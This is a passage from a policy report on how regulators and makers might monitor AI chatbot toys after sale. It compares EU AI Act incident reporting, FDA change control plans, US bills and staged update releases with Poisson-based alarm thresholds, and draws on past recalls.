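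The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures under the EU's market surveillance regulation, and these can include a recall. It must also notify the Commission. No other scheme discussed here has such a short path from a company's report to a possible recall.

Companies still lack final guidance on what to report. The law required the European Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft and a reporting form that September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025) and took comments until 7 November. Latham & Watkins (*European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*) expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft after the July amendments. The delay matters because, according to DLA Piper (2025),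 companies had widely criticised the definition of a serious incident as confusing.

### Do these duties apply to toys yet?

Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a database of digital laws, gives 2 August 2026 as the date both duties began to apply to AI in products such as toys. The two articles are formally in force, but they bind only providers of high-risk systems, and the rule that makes AI in a product high-risk doesn't apply until August 2028. Until then, toy makers probably won't have to report anything under these articles.

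Some toys will be exempt for longer. Under the transitional rules on EUR-Lex, if one unit of a model was lawfully on the market before the 2028 date, the company can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A Bruno that first went on sale in 2026 could therefore still be on sale in 2032 with no monitoring plan. Switching to another language model ought to count as a significant design change, but the maker has an obvious reason to call it minor.

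The companies that supply the largest general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, without undue delay, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. If Bruno's supplier is one of them, it might have to report a burn that the toy maker doesn't have to report, though it would first have to hear about it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

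### Agreeing on changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration has the most developed answer to planned changes. Normally, a company that significantly changes a medical device has to ask the agency for a new authorisation. In 2022, Congress let companies avoid this for changes covered by a **predetermined change control plan**, which the agency reviews along with the device. The agency's guidance of December 2024 on AI devices recommends three parts:

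1. **A description of the modifications.** The company lists the specific changes it wants to make, such as retraining the model on data from another type of scanner.
2. **A modification protocol.** It sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test each new version and release it. The protocol includes pass marks, and a version that misses them doesn't go out.
3. **An impact assessment.** The company weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, both singly and in combination, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

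A change outside the plan generally needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Congress also let the agency require that a plan provide for notification if the device doesn't work as intended after a change.

A plan for Bruno might allow a newer version of the same supplier's model if it passes 3,000 test conversations, and new filter rules if they pass a shorter test. Switching suppliers would need new approval. With these limits, the maker couldn't claim that every later switch was planned.

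Change plans are attached to authorisations, which American toys don't have, so no official is available to approve a plan for a toy. The laboratory that tests the toy could perhaps review the plan instead, but only if the toy standard had a requirement on speech for the plan to meet. A change plan also doesn't detect harm once a product is in use. Medical device companies have to report deaths and serious injuries separately, usually within 30 days, and many of those reports go into a public database. The agency's power to order recalls is also separate from the plan.

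### Maryland's panel

The Maryland bill that died in 2026, sponsored by Delegate Coley and ten others, would have set up an Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Review Panel in the attorney general's office. According to the Maryland General Assembly, the panel would have carried out its own audits of AI toys on sale in the state and recommended changes to the law. It would have reported to legislators every year from December 2027.

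The audits are the valuable part, because the panel could have picked a toy without waiting for its maker to report anything. The EU already does something similar with cars. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) describes how authorities can retest production vehicles against broad requirements, without a fixed list of test cases that a manufacturer could prepare for. An inspector could buy a Bruno every few months and test it the same way.

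But an annual report is too slow for a product that can change overnight. Although the bill would have given makers 48 hours to tell parents about a data breach, it didn't require them to report dangerous answers, such as a bear teaching children to light matches. It also didn't make clear whether the panel could order the bill's mandatory recall itself.

### The SAFE KIDS Act and other proposals

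The *SAFE KIDS Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill from Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff, covers chatbots for children in general. It would require a risk assessment before a chatbot becomes available to children, every year afterwards, and before any update with a "materially different feature or version". Its definition of a chatbot expressly includes updates, so Bruno's maker couldn't claim that the new model was outside the law. The February switch would surely need an assessment.

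The bill would also let parents, teachers, researchers, employees and campaign groups report incidents to the provider, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would set up its own channel within 180 days of enactment. Reportable incidents would include content that promotes harm to children, so a parent could report a lesson about matches before anyone was burned. However, the provider would have to share the reports it receives with law enforcement only on request, so the FTC might never learn that forty parents had complained to Bruno's maker.

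An independent auditor would test the chatbot every year. The FTC would get the full report in confidence, and the public would get summaries from the company and in an FTC registry. The payment rules seem confused, though. The company must pay for the audit, but the auditor can't take money from any chatbot provider during the audit or in the three years before it. Read literally, the rules would bar an auditor paid by a provider this year from doing another audit for three years. An FTC fund that collects fees from companies and pays the auditors would be simpler.

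The bill does not explicitly include a power to order recalls. A violation involving a missing safeguard would cost the company $1,000 per user, or $30 million if Bruno has 30,000 users, and a court could order other relief to compel compliance. A judge might use that power to make the company turn off Bruno's conversation feature, but refunds are less certain.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has an AI incidents monitor and published a common reporting framework in 2025. The European Commission wants its incident reporting rules to align with both. The monitor relies on news coverage, so it is useful for spotting patterns across countries but would usually pick up Bruno later than a campaign group would. The framework could be more useful if it led national authorities to record the product version in the same way.

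Ferrario recommends standard reports, and Pendley wants test records. Together, these proposals suggest a register of product versions that lists each one's model, instructions, filters, dates of use and test results. Regulators would see the full register, and parents would see a short summary. None of the laws and bills discussed here clearly requires such a register, or makes a company tell parents when it changes the model.

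| Scheme | Who reports | Trigger | Who sees the information | Can it lead to a recall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act monitoring plan | The provider gathers its own data | Continuous | The provider; authorities on request | Indirectly, if the data reveal a breach |
| AI Act incident report | The provider | Death, serious harm to health or another listed harm | National authority and the Commission | Yes, the authority must act within seven days |
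| Medical device change plan | The device maker | An application, then each planned change | The US regulator; the public sees a summary | Not by itself |
| Maryland panel | The maker and the panel | Before sale, yearly and after significant changes | The panel and legislators; the public sees a summary | Yes, as a penalty |
| SAFE KIDS Act | The provider, an auditor and outsiders | Incidents, yearly audits and materially different versions | The FTC; the public sees summaries | It names no recall power |
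| Version register | The maker | Every material change | Regulators; parents see a summary | Not by itself, but it would identify the affected toys |

### Releasing an update to 1,000 toys first

Even a maker with no legal duty to monitor can limit the damage from a bad update by releasing it in stages. Suppose Bruno's new model has passed its tests. The maker gives it to 1,000 bears, chosen at random from those whose families have agreed to take part, and leaves the other 29,000 on the old version. Each bear has two conversations a day, and the software normally flags 0.1% of them.

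At two conversations a day each, the 1,000 bears have 1,000 × 2 × 3 = 6,000 conversations in three days. If the new model is no worse than the old one, the maker should expect no more than 6,000 × 0.001 = 6 flags.

The actual number will vary by chance. If the flags are independent of each other, it roughly follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events. With an expected number λ, the probability of exactly k flags is

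P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

With λ = 6, the probability of 13 or more flags is about 0.9%, and the probability of 12 or more is about 2%. A maker that wants fewer than one false alarm in a hundred releases should therefore stop a release at 13 flags.

| True share of conversations flagged | Expected flags in three days | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (no change) | 6 | 0.9% |
| 0.2% | 12 | 42% |
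| 0.3% | 18 | 91% |
| 0.5% | 30 | More than 99.9% |

The alarm catches a tripled rate about 90% of the time but misses a doubled rate more than half the time. If the maker counts flags over a full week instead, it should expect 14 and can set the alarm at 24, which keeps false alarms below 1% and catches a doubled rate about 80% of the time.

If the rate triples, the 1,000 bears produce about 18 flagged conversations in three days. A release to all 30,000 would have produced about 540.

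A maker that releases an update every week has about a 37% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A false alarm means spending a few hours reading transcripts, which seems acceptable.

One child who repeats a rude word all afternoon can set off ten flags, so the maker should count at most one flag per bear per day and calculate the normal rate the same way. The normal rate can also change. Around Halloween, for example, every bear will probably talk more about knives and blood. The maker can allow for this by comparing bears on the new version with the 29,000 on the old one over the same three days.

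For the worst answers, the maker should stop the release after one confirmed case, such as a bear explaining how to light matches, rather than wait for 13 flags. Even if no such answer appears in three days and 6,000 conversations, by the rule of three the true rate could still be 0.05%, or about 30 a day once all 30,000 bears have the update.

### Does monitoring a toy mean recording children?

Small children tell their toys things that they don't tell adults, so a company that stores every conversation to protect them creates a new danger. The software is also most likely to flag the most sensitive conversations, because a child who tells a toy that somebody hit them will use words that it looks for.

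The U.S. Senate bill deals with this by having auditors use test accounts instead of children's own conversations. This protects privacy well and is enough to find many faults. But test accounts can't show how often children hear dangerous answers, which is probably why the bill requires risk assessments to consider data from actual use.

A reasonable compromise is to count unsafe replies without storing the conversations. The server already has to process what the child says to reply. It can then check the reply, add any unsafe one to a count for that version and type of danger, and delete the words. These counts are enough for the staged release. For flagged conversations, the maker could keep a few lines around the unsafe answer for perhaps 30 days, with the parents' consent, and restrict who can read them. Consent also matters legally because COPPA covers voice recordings.

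Deleting the words means nobody can check the old conversations if the flagging software turns out to be faulty. Parents who refuse consent may also differ from those who agree, so the sample could mislead. Retail Consumer Products Law notes that Maryland's bill would have let parents turn off data collection without losing the toy's main functions, and would have limited storage to 12 months unless parents renewed their consent. These rules are sensible, and a slightly worse sample seems acceptable in exchange.

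### Missed harms, small companies and silent suppliers

Automatic flags miss some unsafe behaviour. The model in a toy bear may slowly encourage a child to prefer the bear to other children without ever producing a sentence that looks unsafe. A new model might also phrase dangerous advice in a way the software doesn't recognise, so the rate of flags could fall while the toy becomes more dangerous.

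Having people read a random sample of unflagged conversations is of limited use. If one in 2,000 contains something dangerous, a reviewer has to read about 2,000 children's private conversations to find it. Test accounts are better for finding known dangers. To detect slow emotional harm, the maker would probably need studies that follow consenting families over months, and an alarm based on three days of data cannot replace them.

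If 30,000 bears produce 60 flags a day and each flag takes two minutes to review, one person would spend two hours a day on them. Small companies will object that they don't have the staff. The work is a burden for a firm of three people, but not an absurd one for a company that has sold nearly $3 million worth of bears. The AI Act also requires monitoring to be proportionate. A company that can't manage two hours a day could release fewer updates or sell a bear that plays recorded stories instead.

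The objection about suppliers is harder to answer, because a toy maker can't report a change it doesn't know about, and can't release an update in stages if the supplier changes the model for every customer at once. The maker should use a fixed version of the model where the supplier offers one, and its contract should require notice before any change. Asking the model test questions every hour may reveal a change the supplier doesn't disclose, though not the reason for it.

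The AI Act will put some pressure on suppliers. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Breaches can now lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with lower limits for small companies, according to Osborne Clarke. But this duty, too, won't apply to AI in toys until August 2028. Until then, a toy company with 30,000 customers has little power to make a large AI company share information.

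### Does reporting lead to earlier recalls?

There seems to be no evidence either way on monitoring AI toys after sale, because no law that clearly requires it applies to them yet. The evidence from older products is mixed.

The most encouraging case is the ASR, an artificial hip made by DePuy. Australia's national registry of joint replacements showed from 2007 that surgeons had to replace the ASR unusually often. DePuy withdrew it from sale in Australia in December 2009 and recalled it worldwide in August 2010. The registry probably brought the recall forward, since doctors in separate hospitals would have taken longer to see the pattern. But more than two years passed between the first warning and the Australian withdrawal.

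In a 2017 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Resnic and colleagues used software to monitor a registry of heart procedures for complications with a device that seals the artery afterwards. The software raised an alert within the first 12 months of data. This is good evidence that automatic monitoring can find a problem early, but someone still has to act on the alert before a product is recalled.

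General Motors' faulty ignition switches are a counterexample. The switches could turn off the engine while the car was moving and disable the airbags. Carmakers had been sending American regulators early warning data on deaths, injuries and complaints since 2003, under a law that Congress passed after a scandal over Firestone tyres. In 2007 an official at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration proposed an investigation into airbags that failed to inflate in these cars, but the agency decided against it. GM recalled the cars in 2014, and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

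The agency had reports for years and didn't recognise what they meant. Bruno's flags could also go unheeded if they go to an office where nobody has the time to read them or the power to stop an update. The seven-day limit in Article 73 is promising because it sets a deadline for the authority as well as the company, though it hasn't yet been tested in a real case involving a toy.
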